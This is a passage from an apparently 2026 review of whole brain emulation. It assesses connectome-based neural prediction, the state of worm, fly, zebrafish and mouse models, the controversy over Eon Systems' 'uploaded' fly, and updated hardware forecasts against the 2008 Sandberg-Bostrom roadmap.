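Peptides can't explain the whole difference, because the predictions remained poor in the mutants. The worm model also used standard assumptions about how quickly neurons respond, and real responses varied between trials and animals. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against models that combine only a wiring diagram with standard assumptions about neurons, but weaker evidence against a model with better information about each cell. A later simulation in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* also grouped the neurons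 differently from the measured atlas, though the two covered somewhat different sets of neurons.

A connectome may also reveal less about neurons' activity when the neurons are more densely connected. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reproduce their activity using only their wiring and task. The typical correlation between real and predicted activity was 0.85 when a tenth of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80 percent did. With even a noisy estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density, which makes the link between synapse size and strength especially valuable. However, signals in these networks travelled in only one direction, whereas brains contain many loops.

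Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied networks with loops in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They gave a "student" network the same connection strengths as a "teacher" network, but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons. The student could learn the teacher's task and still have quite different activity. When they also trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it usually predicted the activity of the rest. The number of recorded neurons needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, so it could be far smaller than the total number of neurons.

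This is encouraging for large brains, but the student started with perfect wiring and the right kind of equations. A worm model that left out peptides would have imperfect wiring and the wrong kind of equations.

### Recordings and wiring from the same mouse

MICrONS, which paired recordings of neural activity with a map of the wiring, provides the largest test in a mammal. According to Schons in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, the team recorded calcium signals from about 75,000 neurons for around two hours, at 6 to 10 images per second. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used these data in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) to show that neurons with similar visual responses are more likely to connect, even after allowing for how close together their fibres run.

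This shows that structure and function are related in the mouse, but only as a tendency across many pairs. One neuron's wiring would not be enough to predict its behaviour with much confidence. The imaging was also too slow to time individual spikes, which last about a millisecond.

### Re-rating the 2008 complications

Sandberg and Bostrom listed 13 features that a basic neuron model might leave out. They informally estimated how likely an emulation was to need each one and how much trouble it would cause. The evidence most affects the ratings for chemical signals and glia, the non-neuronal cells that support and surround neurons.

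| Complication | Needed? (2008) | Difficulty (2008) | Needed? (suggested, 2026) | Difficulty (suggested, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown transmitters and modulators | Very likely | Minor | Very likely | Medium or worse |
| Volume transmission | Somewhat likely | Medium | Very likely | Medium or worse |
| Glia | Possible | Minor | Likely | Medium |
| Electric field effects | Possible | Medium | Possible | Medium |

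**Unknown transmitters and modulators.** Modulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond to other signals. Sandberg and Bostrom expected undiscovered modulators to resemble known ones, so adding them to a model would be a minor problem. Researchers were finding the matching chemical for seven or eight "orphan" receptors a year, and Sandberg and Bostrom forecast that at that rate the search would finish in about 20 years and yield around 50 new transmitters.

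The worm experiments support the judgement that an emulation would need these signals, but not the judgement that the problem is minor. The worm has about 150 known or predicted peptide receptors, and Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues had a sufficiently sensitive match for only 51. A model would also have to specify where each chemical goes and what it does to each cell. In their text, Sandberg and Bostrom call building quantitative models of these interactions "a sizeable challenge", which fits the later evidence better than their table does.

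Modellers may not be able to infer how an animal's neurons behave from those of a related species either. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* reports that worm species with matching types of neurons differ in which neurons make particular peptides and receptors.

**Volume transmission** is signalling by chemicals that spread through the fluid between cells. Sandberg and Bostrom cited simulations in which dopamine from a single release remained detectable up to 20 micrometres away. In the worm, Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues examined 23 receptors that each had a single matching peptide. For 21 of them, at least one neuron with the receptor touched no neuron that made the peptide, so the peptide would have to spread through the fluid to reach it. They also cite evidence that most or all neurons in the mouse cortex make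 several peptides and have receptors for them. Calculating how a chemical spreads is easier than measuring its release and effects. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models still omit neuromodulation.

**Glia.** Sandberg and Bostrom thought that glia might increase an emulation's storage needs at least tenfold but would add less to the processing, because they act slowly. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior* (2019), Yu Mu and colleagues put larval zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming did not move them forward. After repeated failures, the fish stopped trying for a while. Before they stopped, calcium built up in certain glial cells, and disabling those cells kept the fish from giving up. An emulation without glia would get this behaviour wrong unless the modeller added a substitute. Schons says that scans capture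 glia, but nobody has yet mapped them and their molecules at the scale of a connectome.

**Electric field effects.** Active neurons create weak electric fields that can affect their neighbours. In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons* (2011), Costas Anastassiou and colleagues applied such fields to slices of rat cortex. The fields changed a cell's voltage by less than half a millivolt but could still shift the timing of its spikes. It is unclear whether leaving this effect out of an emulation would change the animal's behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that modelling the fields would take around 10 terabytes of memory, a small addition to the 10,000 they allowed for level 5.

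### Why recording became a separate capability

The three capabilities in the 2008 plan did not include recording neural activity. Sandberg and Bostrom expected researchers to record from living neurons, but mainly to learn general rules that they could apply to a scan of someone else's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues added recording to the list, and want activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual wherever possible.

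The T4c neurons show that the same wiring can support opposite behaviours, and that measuring the living circuit can decide between them. Observing a brain is often not enough, since two neurons may fire together only because a third drives both. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore also call for experiments that activate or silence chosen neurons, as Randi and colleagues did in the worm.

The purpose is not to save the brain's activity at the moment of death. Sandberg and Bostrom thought losing this activity would probably erase only the most recent memories, since people can recover from comas and from near-drowning in cold water after brain activity has stopped.

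Schons gives the following figures for the largest recordings that can distinguish individual neurons.

| Animal | Neurons recorded at once | Share of neurons | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | About 150 | 50% | Mostly 10 or fewer |
| Larval zebrafish | More than 70,000 | 70–80% | About 1 |
| Fruit fly | About 1,500 | 1% | 8–12 |
| Mouse | Up to 1 million | 1–2% | About 6–10 |
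| Human | Hundreds | Close to 0% | Electrodes, not images |

No one has recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even at these slow speeds. Zanichelli and colleagues set a harder target, in which the recording must also show every spike. Randi and colleagues covered 99 percent of the neurons in the worm's head, but only by combining data from many worms.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, or tenfold every eight or nine years. Going from recording a million mouse neurons at 10 images per second to recording all 70 million at 200 images per second would take a 1,400-fold increase. At the same pace, that would happen in the early 2050s, but Schons thinks it may not happen until late this century, if at all. Light scatters in brain tissue, so recording deep neurons is harder than recording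 more of those near the surface. He thinks doing the same for a human brain could take centuries or prove impossible.

### Using molecular labels instead

If researchers cannot record an entire large brain, they will need another way to get the missing information for an emulation. Schons proposes training software on small pieces of brain for which researchers have recordings, wiring maps and labels for important molecules. The software would learn how structure relates to activity, then predict activity in brains that nobody had recorded. He compares this to speech recognition. OpenAI's Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of audio paired with text and can transcribe voices that were not in its training data.

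Schons's plan would record two pieces of brain from each animal, each about one cubic millimetre, for around ten hours at 200 images per second or more. One piece would come from a fixed set of regions, so that the software could compare individuals. The other would come from a different place each time, until the samples covered the whole brain. Expansion microscopy would then supply the wiring and the labels. Schons thinks each cubic millimetre might eventually cost $0.5 million to $5 million, compared with $100 million for MICrONS. At two pieces per animal, fifty animals would therefore cost $50 million to $500 million.

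Labels would fill some of the most important gaps. They could identify silent synapses and provide the signs that the fly model had to get from gene expression data. They would also show which cells in the brain being copied have the receptors for a given peptide, so modellers would not have to assume that its receptors matched another animal's.

But Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues already had much of this information for the worm, and it showed them where signals could travel but not what effects they would have. Cutting such small samples would also sever many neurons whose fibres run for several millimetres, and labels on dead tissue can't show how modulator levels rise and fall over a day. Schons calls the idea speculative and unproven.

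The proposal would reduce the need for recording but not eliminate it, because the software must first learn from recordings of living tissue. A mouse experiment could test the proposal by training the software on recordings from some brain regions and checking how well it predicts recordings from others. Applying it to people would be harder. Surgeons can record from only a few hundred human neurons at a time, so most of the training data would have to come from other animals, and there would be very little human data to check the predictions against.

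## Emulating worms, flies, fish and mice

Sandberg and Bostrom expected researchers to emulate small animals before attempting a human brain. By late 2026, computer models of worms, flies and fish could crawl, feed or hold their position in a current, but none met the roadmap's criteria for an emulation. No one had shown that a model kept anything the original animal had learned.

### From worm to human

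Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into two phases. In the first, researchers would find out how much detail an emulation needs, show that they could deduce function from scans, and automate the process from tissue sample to working model. In the second, they would apply that process to larger and larger brains. They would probably start with a worm or another animal whose nervous system always has the same cells, then move on to a snail or insect that can learn, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a person. Their list of milestones has no dates.

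Three of the roadmap's success criteria are useful for judging animal models:

- A *functional* emulation produces a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as a waking state or slow-wave sleep.
- A *species-generic* emulation produces the species' full range of behaviour and can learn as the animal does.
- An *individual* emulation is more like one particular brain than any other, and keeps most of its memories and skills.

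Sandberg and Bostrom also described a lesser milestone, the organism simulation. This combines a nervous system, a body and an environment, but uses general knowledge of the species instead of a scan of one animal. They said it would not be a true emulation.

Zanichelli and colleagues later defined a "minimal brain emulation" by what the model contains, including a complete and verified connectome, neurons with multiple compartments, diverse cell types, interacting chemical modulators, and connections that can grow or disappear. A model with all of these features could still be inaccurate, so they treat them only as minimum requirements.

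In their closing discussion, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that there "do not appear to exist any obstacles to attempting" an invertebrate emulation in 2008.

### Computers for animal brains

The roadmap's capacity dates for animals assume that the computing power needed is proportional to the number of synapses. A mouse has 0.1 percent of a human's synapses, so emulating it takes a thousandth of the computing power, a difference of three tenfold gains. Each tenfold gain takes 6.4 years on the trend for ordinary computers and 3.7 years on the trend for supercomputers, so the mouse dates are about 19 and 11 years earlier than the human ones.

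| Mouse brain, $1 million of processing | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers, as printed | Supercomputers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| Level 5 | 2049 | 2022 | 2030 |

The last column corrects the 7.4-year error in the roadmap's supercomputer dates.

The hardware for a level 4 emulation of a mouse now costs well under a million dollars. Ten RTX 5090 graphics cards have a combined peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS at 32-bit precision and a total list price of about $20,000. The 8 terabytes of memory would have cost about $92,000 even at the high prices of March 2026. Level 5 needs 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPS by the roadmap's figures, about 200 times what a million dollars' worth of the same cards provides.

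Emulating insect brains takes far less computing power. A fruit fly brain has roughly 50 million synapses, so by the same rule a level 4 model needs 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOPS. That would have cost about $15,000 in 2008 under the roadmap's price formula. Sandberg and Bostrom were right that computers were already good enough for simple models of insect brains.

### The models so far

The table lists the main models of worms, flies and fish that include either measured wiring or a body.

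| Model | Source of wiring | Neurons | Body | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm (from 2011) | Worm connectome | Several versions, from point neurons to many compartments | Simulated worm | Basic crawling |
| BAAIWorm (2024) | Worm connectome, with fitted synapses | 136, with many compartments each | Simulated worm with 96 muscles | Zigzag crawling guided by a chemical |
| Shiu fly brain (2024) | One female fly's connectome | About 140,000 point neurons | None | Neural responses in feeding and grooming |
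| Eon's embodied fly (2026) | Same as the Shiu model | Same, plus a model of the visual system | Simulated fly with 87 joints | Walking to food, grooming and feeding |
| Zebrafish eye-movement circuit (2024) | Part of one larva's brainstem | About 3,000 simple units | None | How neurons respond to eye position |
| simZFish (2024) | Inferred from recordings | Groups of neurons as single units | Simulated fish and a robot | Holding position in moving water |

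### Why the worm's 302 neurons were not enough

Biologists already had the connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, which made it an obvious candidate for the first emulation. But Sandberg and Bostrom noted that researchers still lacked detailed measurements of its neurons' electrical behaviour, probably because the cells are so small. They suggested that snails or fruit flies might be easier to emulate.

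OpenWorm, a community project, had this problem. Researchers had recorded only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed values from similar channels in other species. Signals also travelled only from the simulated neurons to the body, so the model could not respond to the results of its own movements. The model can crawl, but following smells, finding a comfortable temperature and learning are still goals.

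BAAIWorm, built by a team in Beijing, added the missing feedback. When the virtual worm moves, the chemical signal around it changes, and its neurons respond. The team compared five model neurons with electrical recordings and estimated the properties of the rest from cells with similar roles. They then adjusted the synapses until the neurons' activity rose and fell together much as in living worms. This match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction because the team used the pattern to build the model.

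In a more informative test, they removed the synapses or the neurons' branches from the model. Activity across the network changed and the simulated worm had trouble moving forward, so the network helped produce the movement. But the model has fewer than half of a real worm's neurons and reproduces only one kind of movement.

Better recordings would help, but they are hard to get because, as Schons explains, a crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Zanichelli and colleagues write that no worm simulation includes neuropeptides, although the 2023 signalling experiments showed how much these chemicals matter.

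Biologists assembled the original worm connectome from five animals, so it doesn't describe any single worm. Later maps of individual worms suggest that as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between animals of the same age and sex. Nobody knows how much these differences affect behaviour.

Another approach is to ignore the wiring and learn directly from recordings. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Extending this to about two minutes would take roughly 30 times as much data, and the result would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

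Lack of organisation may also explain part of the slow progress. Many laboratories study the worm, but none has all the skills needed to build a full model, and they collect data in different formats. In 2023 a group proposed measuring how every neuron responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. Until someone funds such a project, the failure to emulate the worm is only moderate evidence that emulation itself is harder than Sandberg and Bostrom thought. It does show that a connectome alone was not enough, as they had warned.

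### A fly brain that responds to sugar

Fruit flies have about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, yet models of them have done better. Philip Shiu and colleagues built one in 2024 from the connectome of a female fly's brain. They added little to it, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Every neuron had the same electrical properties. The strength of a connection was its number of synapses, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition, multiplied by a single constant that the team found by trial and error.

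When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the wiring to cells involved in feeding. Schons writes that the resulting patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But the team had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model did not fly, sing, socialise or learn.

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected this brain model to a virtual body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He credited the accuracy to the wiring, the synapse counts, the signs and the simple neuron model. These are all parts of Shiu's brain model, so the figure probably comes from tests of that model's predictions. Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026),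 includes no test of the embodied fly that would produce the 91% figure.

According to that account, the system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae or sugar on a leg, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. Activity spreads through the brain model.
3. The software reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
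4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

The brain model sets the speed and direction, while a separate controller, trained to imitate real flies, moves the legs. In a living fly, thousands of neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, control walking. Eon used a handful of the fly's more than one thousand descending neurons and chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. The company described the activity in the visual system as "decorative" because that activity had little influence on behaviour.

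### The dispute over the "uploaded" fly

Critics objected that the video revealed little about the brain model. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if the connectome were replaced by a short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed on contact with sugar and otherwise walk. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body already able to balance and walk can hide a brain model's mistakes by turning badly timed signals into normal steps.

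Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues tested a similar concern by connecting a worm's connectome to a fly's body. They used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thinks a random network might also work in Eon's system. He said Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to tell whether its model was any better.

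Brunton's experiment shows that lifelike walking is poor evidence for a faithful brain model. It doesn't show that Eon's connectome did nothing, because the two systems link brain and body differently. Eon says it set these links by hand, while Brunton's team trained theirs. A fairer test would keep Eon's body and links but scramble the wiring within the brain. If the simulated fly still found food and groomed at the right times, the real wiring would be contributing little. Eon's account includes no such test.

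Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, conceded much of the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg defended the word "upload", saying that uploading comes in degrees. In its technical account, Eon was more careful than Andregg had been in his announcement, and said the results did not prove that structure alone could recover all of a fly's behaviour.

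Some of the strongest criticism came from Kenneth Hayworth, an Eon adviser who had attended the 2007 workshop. He said he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Robin Hanson, another adviser and workshop participant, reposted the comment. The roadmap's term "organism simulation" is a better fit than "upload", because it is close to what Eon was trying to build, a brain model joined to a generic body and environment.

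The male fly connectome that Google and Janelia announced in September 2026 includes the nerve cord, so modellers can now try to simulate the path from the brain's commands to the neurons that drive the muscles. Hobbyists soon connected the new map to video games, but Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available source code did not run a full loop from senses to movement. One that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of vision, according to its creator. Mineault still considers a full loop through an intact connectome a research problem.

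### Zebrafish and mice

Larval zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons and transparent brains, so researchers can record activity in most of the brain while the animal responds to images. Each existing model uses only part of what an emulation needs. A model of the eye-movement circuit uses real wiring from one fish but covers only about 2.4 percent of the brain. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons in 20 other fish would respond to eye position. Another model, simZFish, has a realistic body, and its robot version can hold its place in a stream using vision alone, but its builders inferred its circuit from recordings.

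A third model, by Immer and colleagues, predicts activity across almost the whole brain. They trained it on about 1.4 hours of recordings from one fish, without using wiring data or simulating a body. Training it first on two other fish did not help.

Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome of the fish used for this third model to appear within a year or so of their 2025 report. Modellers could then compare a nearly complete set of recordings from a vertebrate brain with the wiring of that same brain. Another larval brain still needed several years of proofreading. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) already counts the zebrafish among animals with complete connectomes, which seems premature given that schedule.

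Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain, so no model of one uses measured wiring. Schons says that models of the mouse brain cover only particular regions, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. The much larger Fugaku simulation used software-generated wiring.

The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* reports that Eon wants to emulate a complete mouse brain within two years, or by early 2028. That looks very unlikely, because the largest mouse-mapping project under way runs until August 2028 and aims to image only about 2 percent of the brain.

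Success with flies may not carry over to mice. Mineault points out that wiring varies little from fly to fly and determines much of what the brain does, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A model with typical fly wiring can therefore reproduce some behaviours without copying any particular fly, but a mouse model may need more of the individual animal's wiring to work at all.

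### How the models score

None of these models clearly qualifies as a functional emulation. Shiu's fly brain has the best wiring, but unlike a waking brain, most of it stays silent unless the modeller stimulates it. BAAIWorm has more realistic activity across its network, but that network includes fewer than half of the worm's neurons.

The roadmap also included partial emulations, which reproduce one neural system from a scan of a particular brain. The model of the fly's visual system by Lappalainen and colleagues comes closest to this. However, the Carboncopies Foundation notes that the model's circuit is a template based on many repeated units, so it is not a copy of one fly's visual system.

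The species-generic criterion is much further away. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an automated analysis that distinguished more than 100 behavioural states in adult flies, but Eon's fly shows only a few behaviours. None of the models meets the 2025 minimum either. The fly models have no compartments, omit most chemical modulation and have fixed synapses.

A simulated fly made of simple point neurons that behaved and learned exactly like a real one would meet the roadmap's description of a species-generic emulation, but it would fail the 2025 definition because its neurons lack compartments. The roadmap's criteria are the better test of success because nobody knows which biological details are necessary, though the 2025 list is more useful for identifying what a model has probably left out.

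### Learning and memory

Sandberg and Bostrom specified that an invertebrate emulation should include learning. They also suggested training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still gave the trained response. This would be a much harder test than walking or feeding, because a model of an average fly could pass it only by luck.

None of the worm, fly or fish models described here has passed either part of this test. Andregg acknowledged that Eon's fly "cannot form long-term memories", because its neurons have no rules for changing their connections. A model with fixed synapses could still, in principle, retain something the animal learned before death, if the scan captured the right details and the modeller interpreted them correctly.

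Researchers have not managed to read such a memory from a connectome either. A $100,000 prize for decoding a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses was still unclaimed in December 2025. The organisers hoped someone would win it within a few years, though neuroscientists were still debating what should count as non-trivial.

Flies offer a simpler test of individuality. Genetically identical flies can differ in whether they tend to turn left or right, and these preferences last for days. A laboratory could record a fly's preference, scan its brain and see whether a model built from the scan tends to turn the same way. A single match could easily be chance, but matches for 20 flies would be strong evidence that the scans had captured differences between individuals.

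### What "no obstacles" meant

If Sandberg and Bostrom meant only that researchers could attempt an invertebrate emulation in 2008, they were largely right. Computers were fast enough, the worm's connectome was available, and OpenWorm began three years later. For insects, researchers first had to map the brain, which Sandberg and Bostrom called "entirely feasible". Researchers have since shown that it was by mapping fly brains, although the first complete map of an adult fly's brain took until 2024.

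If readers took the claim to mean that success was near, the record clearly contradicts it. Eighteen years later, the evidence still supports the Carboncopies Foundation's assessment that no brain, even one with only a few hundred neurons, has a validated working model. Sandberg and Bostrom did not miss a deadline, since they never gave a date for the first invertebrate emulation. But "no obstacles" was too strong even for emulating the worm, because they had noted earlier in the same document that its electrical measurements were missing.

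## Arrival dates and the funding they assumed

Sandberg and Bostrom came close to giving a date for humans, though not for invertebrates. They concluded that "full human brain emulations should be possible before mid-century" if level 5 models, which reproduce the electrical behaviour of each neuron's compartments, are detailed enough. They thought emulations of simple mammals would be possible one to two decades earlier. This projection is about computers and does not forecast that someone will emulate a person by 2050.

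### What "before mid-century" meant

The conclusion comes at the end of the chapter on computer requirements, just after the tables of capacity dates. The roadmap projected enough memory for a level 5 model by 2019, so processing power was the limiting factor. When processing power would be sufficient depended on how much a project could spend on hardware.

| Hardware budget (level 5, human) | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers, as printed | Supercomputers, corrected |
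|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| $1 billion | 2049 | 2022 | 2030 |

Every date except 2068 falls before mid-century, with or without the correction. The mouse dates are 11 or 19 years earlier, which explains the "one to two decades".

The dates don't include time for scanning a brain, tracing its neurons or working out how they behave. They also assume that the emulation runs in real time, so they aren't a strict lower limit. An emulation that ran a thousand times slower could start 11 or 19 years sooner.

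### Sandberg's probability model

Six years later, one of the roadmap's authors tried to estimate the date of the event itself. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 imaginary futures, each with its own randomly chosen values for the things nobody knew. For each future, the program took these steps:

1. It chose a level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology with a spread of about one level, and used the roadmap's figures to estimate the processing power needed.
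2. It chose a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. It fitted a curve to a random resampling of historical computing data and found the year in which the budget would buy enough power. The curve eventually levelled off, to allow for physical limits.
4. It chose a year between 2014 and 2044 for the start of serious work on scanning a whole brain.
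5. It added a scanning period averaging about ten years, modelled on the effort to sequence the human genome.
6. It added a separate and much more uncertain period for learning to turn scans into working models.

Emulation arrived when the last of the three requirements was ready:

T<sub>emulation</sub> = max(T<sub>hardware</sub>, T<sub>scanning</sub>, T<sub>neuroscience</sub>)

Taking the latest date matters a great deal. If three independent technologies each had an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of having all three by then would be only one in eight. (In the model, scanning and neuroscience share a start date, so they are not fully independent.)

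The median arrival date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 percent came before 2040. This median is almost certainly the source of the 2064 figure attributed to the roadmap in a 2026 scenario analysis.

The median date of 2064 covers only the futures in which emulation arrives. In 20 percent of all the model's futures, computers never became good enough, so the overall chance of emulation by 2064 was about 40 percent. Sandberg warned against treating the 20 percent as a serious estimate. He also assumed that researchers could eventually solve the problem of interpreting scans.

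Two appendices repeat the calculation with different assumptions about computing.

| Computing data and curve | Middle half of arrival dates | Median | Hardware never sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee data, levelling off | 2053–2080 | 2064 | 20% |
| Nordhaus data, levelling off | 2047–2074 | 2059 | 51% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2101–2129 | 2115 | 0% |

The economist Robin Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that the version using the Nordhaus data made computing costs approach a permanent floor by about 2040. Sandberg's exponential version removed the floor, but the median arrival date moved 51 years later. This was because a single exponential fitted to the whole historical record grows more slowly than computers had grown since 2000, while the other curves followed the recent speedup. The choice of past trend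 therefore mattered more than the floor.

Sandberg said readers should take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", because the model mostly combined his own guesses. The model still improves on the roadmap's dates, because it includes scanning and neuroscience. In *Will We Hit a Wall?*, Alstott (2014) argued more generally that most emulation forecasts cover only a fraction of the necessary technologies and so may leave out the slowest one.

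### Checking the model's inputs

Sandberg left memory out of the model because he thought a project would very likely have enough of it many years before it had enough processing power. At level 4 this has turned out to be wrong. Enough graphics cards for the processing would cost about $20 million at list price, slightly less than the memory would have cost even before the recent price rise. At level 5 the assumption still holds, since enough of the same cards would cost around $200 billion and the memory about $116 million at the March 2026 price.

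The slowdown in hardware also counts against the median of 2064, which relied on curves that followed the faster growth after 2000.

The start date is harder to judge. Sandberg meant the point at which researchers moved from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at a whole brain. The best candidate is BRAIN CONNECTS, the American programme that began in 2023. Schons says it aims to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. If BRAIN CONNECTS counts as the start, the model's average scanning period of ten years would end in 2033 with a scanned human brain. That is not credible, because a thousand microscopes working at the speeds achieved on brain tissue would need about 18 years to scan a tenth of a human brain. Either the serious effort has not begun or the model's scanning period was too short.

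Nobody can yet check whether the time allowed for neuroscience was accurate. Sandberg doubted that anyone could estimate it in advance, because researchers would only learn what kind of problem they faced after working on it for a long time.

Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of the main model's futures, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Evidence since 2014 suggests neuroscience's share should be larger. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, calls a shortage of experimental data the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Worms and flies are further evidence, because researchers have had enough computing power to emulate both and still cannot emulate either.

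The order in which the technologies arrive affects how much warning people would get. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that if computing power came last, emulations of larger and larger animals would appear first and society would have time to adapt. If researchers learned to interpret scans only after powerful computers were available, they might go from emulating simple animals to emulating humans quite suddenly. In that case, decades without a convincing worm emulation would be little evidence of how long the remaining steps would take.

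### Recalculating the hardware dates

The record of the world's fastest supercomputers gives a simple way to update the roadmap's dates. TOP500 (2008) lists Roadrunner at 1.026 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS in June 2008, and TOP500 lists LineShine at 2.198 × 10<sup>18</sup> in November 2026. That is a 2,142-fold increase in 18.4 years, so the decade time is

18.4 / log<sub>10</sub>(2,142) = 18.4 / 3.33 ≈ 5.5 years.

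Reaching 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPS from LineShine's speed takes 3.66 more tenfold gains, or about 20 years. Reaching 10<sup>25</sup> takes 6.66 gains, or about 37 years.

Progress slowed during this period. TOP500's *ORNL’s Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) reports that Frontier reached 1.102 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPS in May 2022. Until then, the record had grown tenfold every 4.6 years. It has only doubled since, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take about 15 years.

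| Speed (FLOPS) | Level | Roadmap's printed date | At the average pace since 2008 | At the pace since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 4 | 2019 | Reached in 2022 | Reached in 2022 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 5 | 2033 | 2047 | 2081 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 6 | 2044 | 2063 | 2126 |

The dates in the last column are based on very few machines, and a single unusually large new machine could make them decades earlier. The requirements are also uncertain. If level 5 needs 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPS, as the roadmap's units suggest, the projected date at the average pace is 2041 instead of 2047.

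These are 64-bit speeds, and they don't account for the machines' cost. Frontier cost six times as much as Roadrunner, so a project with a fixed budget would fall further behind the record each year. A machine of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOPS would also draw about 190 gigawatts at LineShine's efficiency. If efficiency keeps improving as it has since Roadrunner, the 2047 machine would still need about one gigawatt.

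At list price, a billion dollars' worth of graphics cards provides roughly 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOPS at 32-bit precision, about 1/200 of the 10<sup>22</sup> printed as the level 5 requirement. If performance per dollar keeps growing tenfold every 14 years, a billion dollars will buy enough in the late 2050s, or in the early 2040s if the correct requirement is 10<sup>21</sup>. The roadmap left unclear which figure is correct, so this estimate can't settle whether its mid-century claim will hold.

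Such dates are a poor guide to progress in emulation itself, as the first row shows. A computer with the processing power the Roadmap lists for a level 4 emulation of a human brain has existed since 2022, but nobody has a scan of a human brain to run on it.

### Which technologies were easiest to forecast

Sandberg and Bostrom expected technologies with a mass market to be the easiest to forecast and those needed only for emulation to be the hardest. They placed grant-funded microscopes and tracing software in between.

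So far, the hardware projections seem to have been less accurate than the one that depended partly on research money. The projection for memory prices was too optimistic by a factor of thousands, and the one for the fastest supercomputer by a factor of 45. The estimate for the thousand-beam microscope, which relied on some research funding, was off by a factor of about five. The comparison is a little unfair to the hardware projections, because they compound a growth rate over many years and the microscope estimate covered only ten, but a mass market clearly did not guarantee a stable trend.

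The market also changed who owns the computers. 翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that five American cloud companies controlled about 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. An emulation project would probably have to rent from these companies and compete with customers who can pay more. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected it to use one of the 500 fastest supercomputers.

Some tasks that Sandberg and Bostrom considered specific to emulation were funded from other sources. Automatic tracing and synapse detection improved without emulation funding because neuroscientists wanted wiring diagrams for their own research and Google developed tracing software. Inferring activity from structure and molecular labels has attracted less effort. Schons calls it "surprisingly underexplored", given how much a large-brain emulation would depend on it.

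### The Human Brain Project

The most expensive attempt to simulate a human brain began with a much bolder promise than anything in the roadmap. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who had started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005, promised in a 2009 lecture to produce a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. In a later article, Markram was more guarded, writing only about what digital brains "may be able" to represent by 2020. He described the planned simulation as a scientific instrument, something like a flight simulator for exploring the brain.

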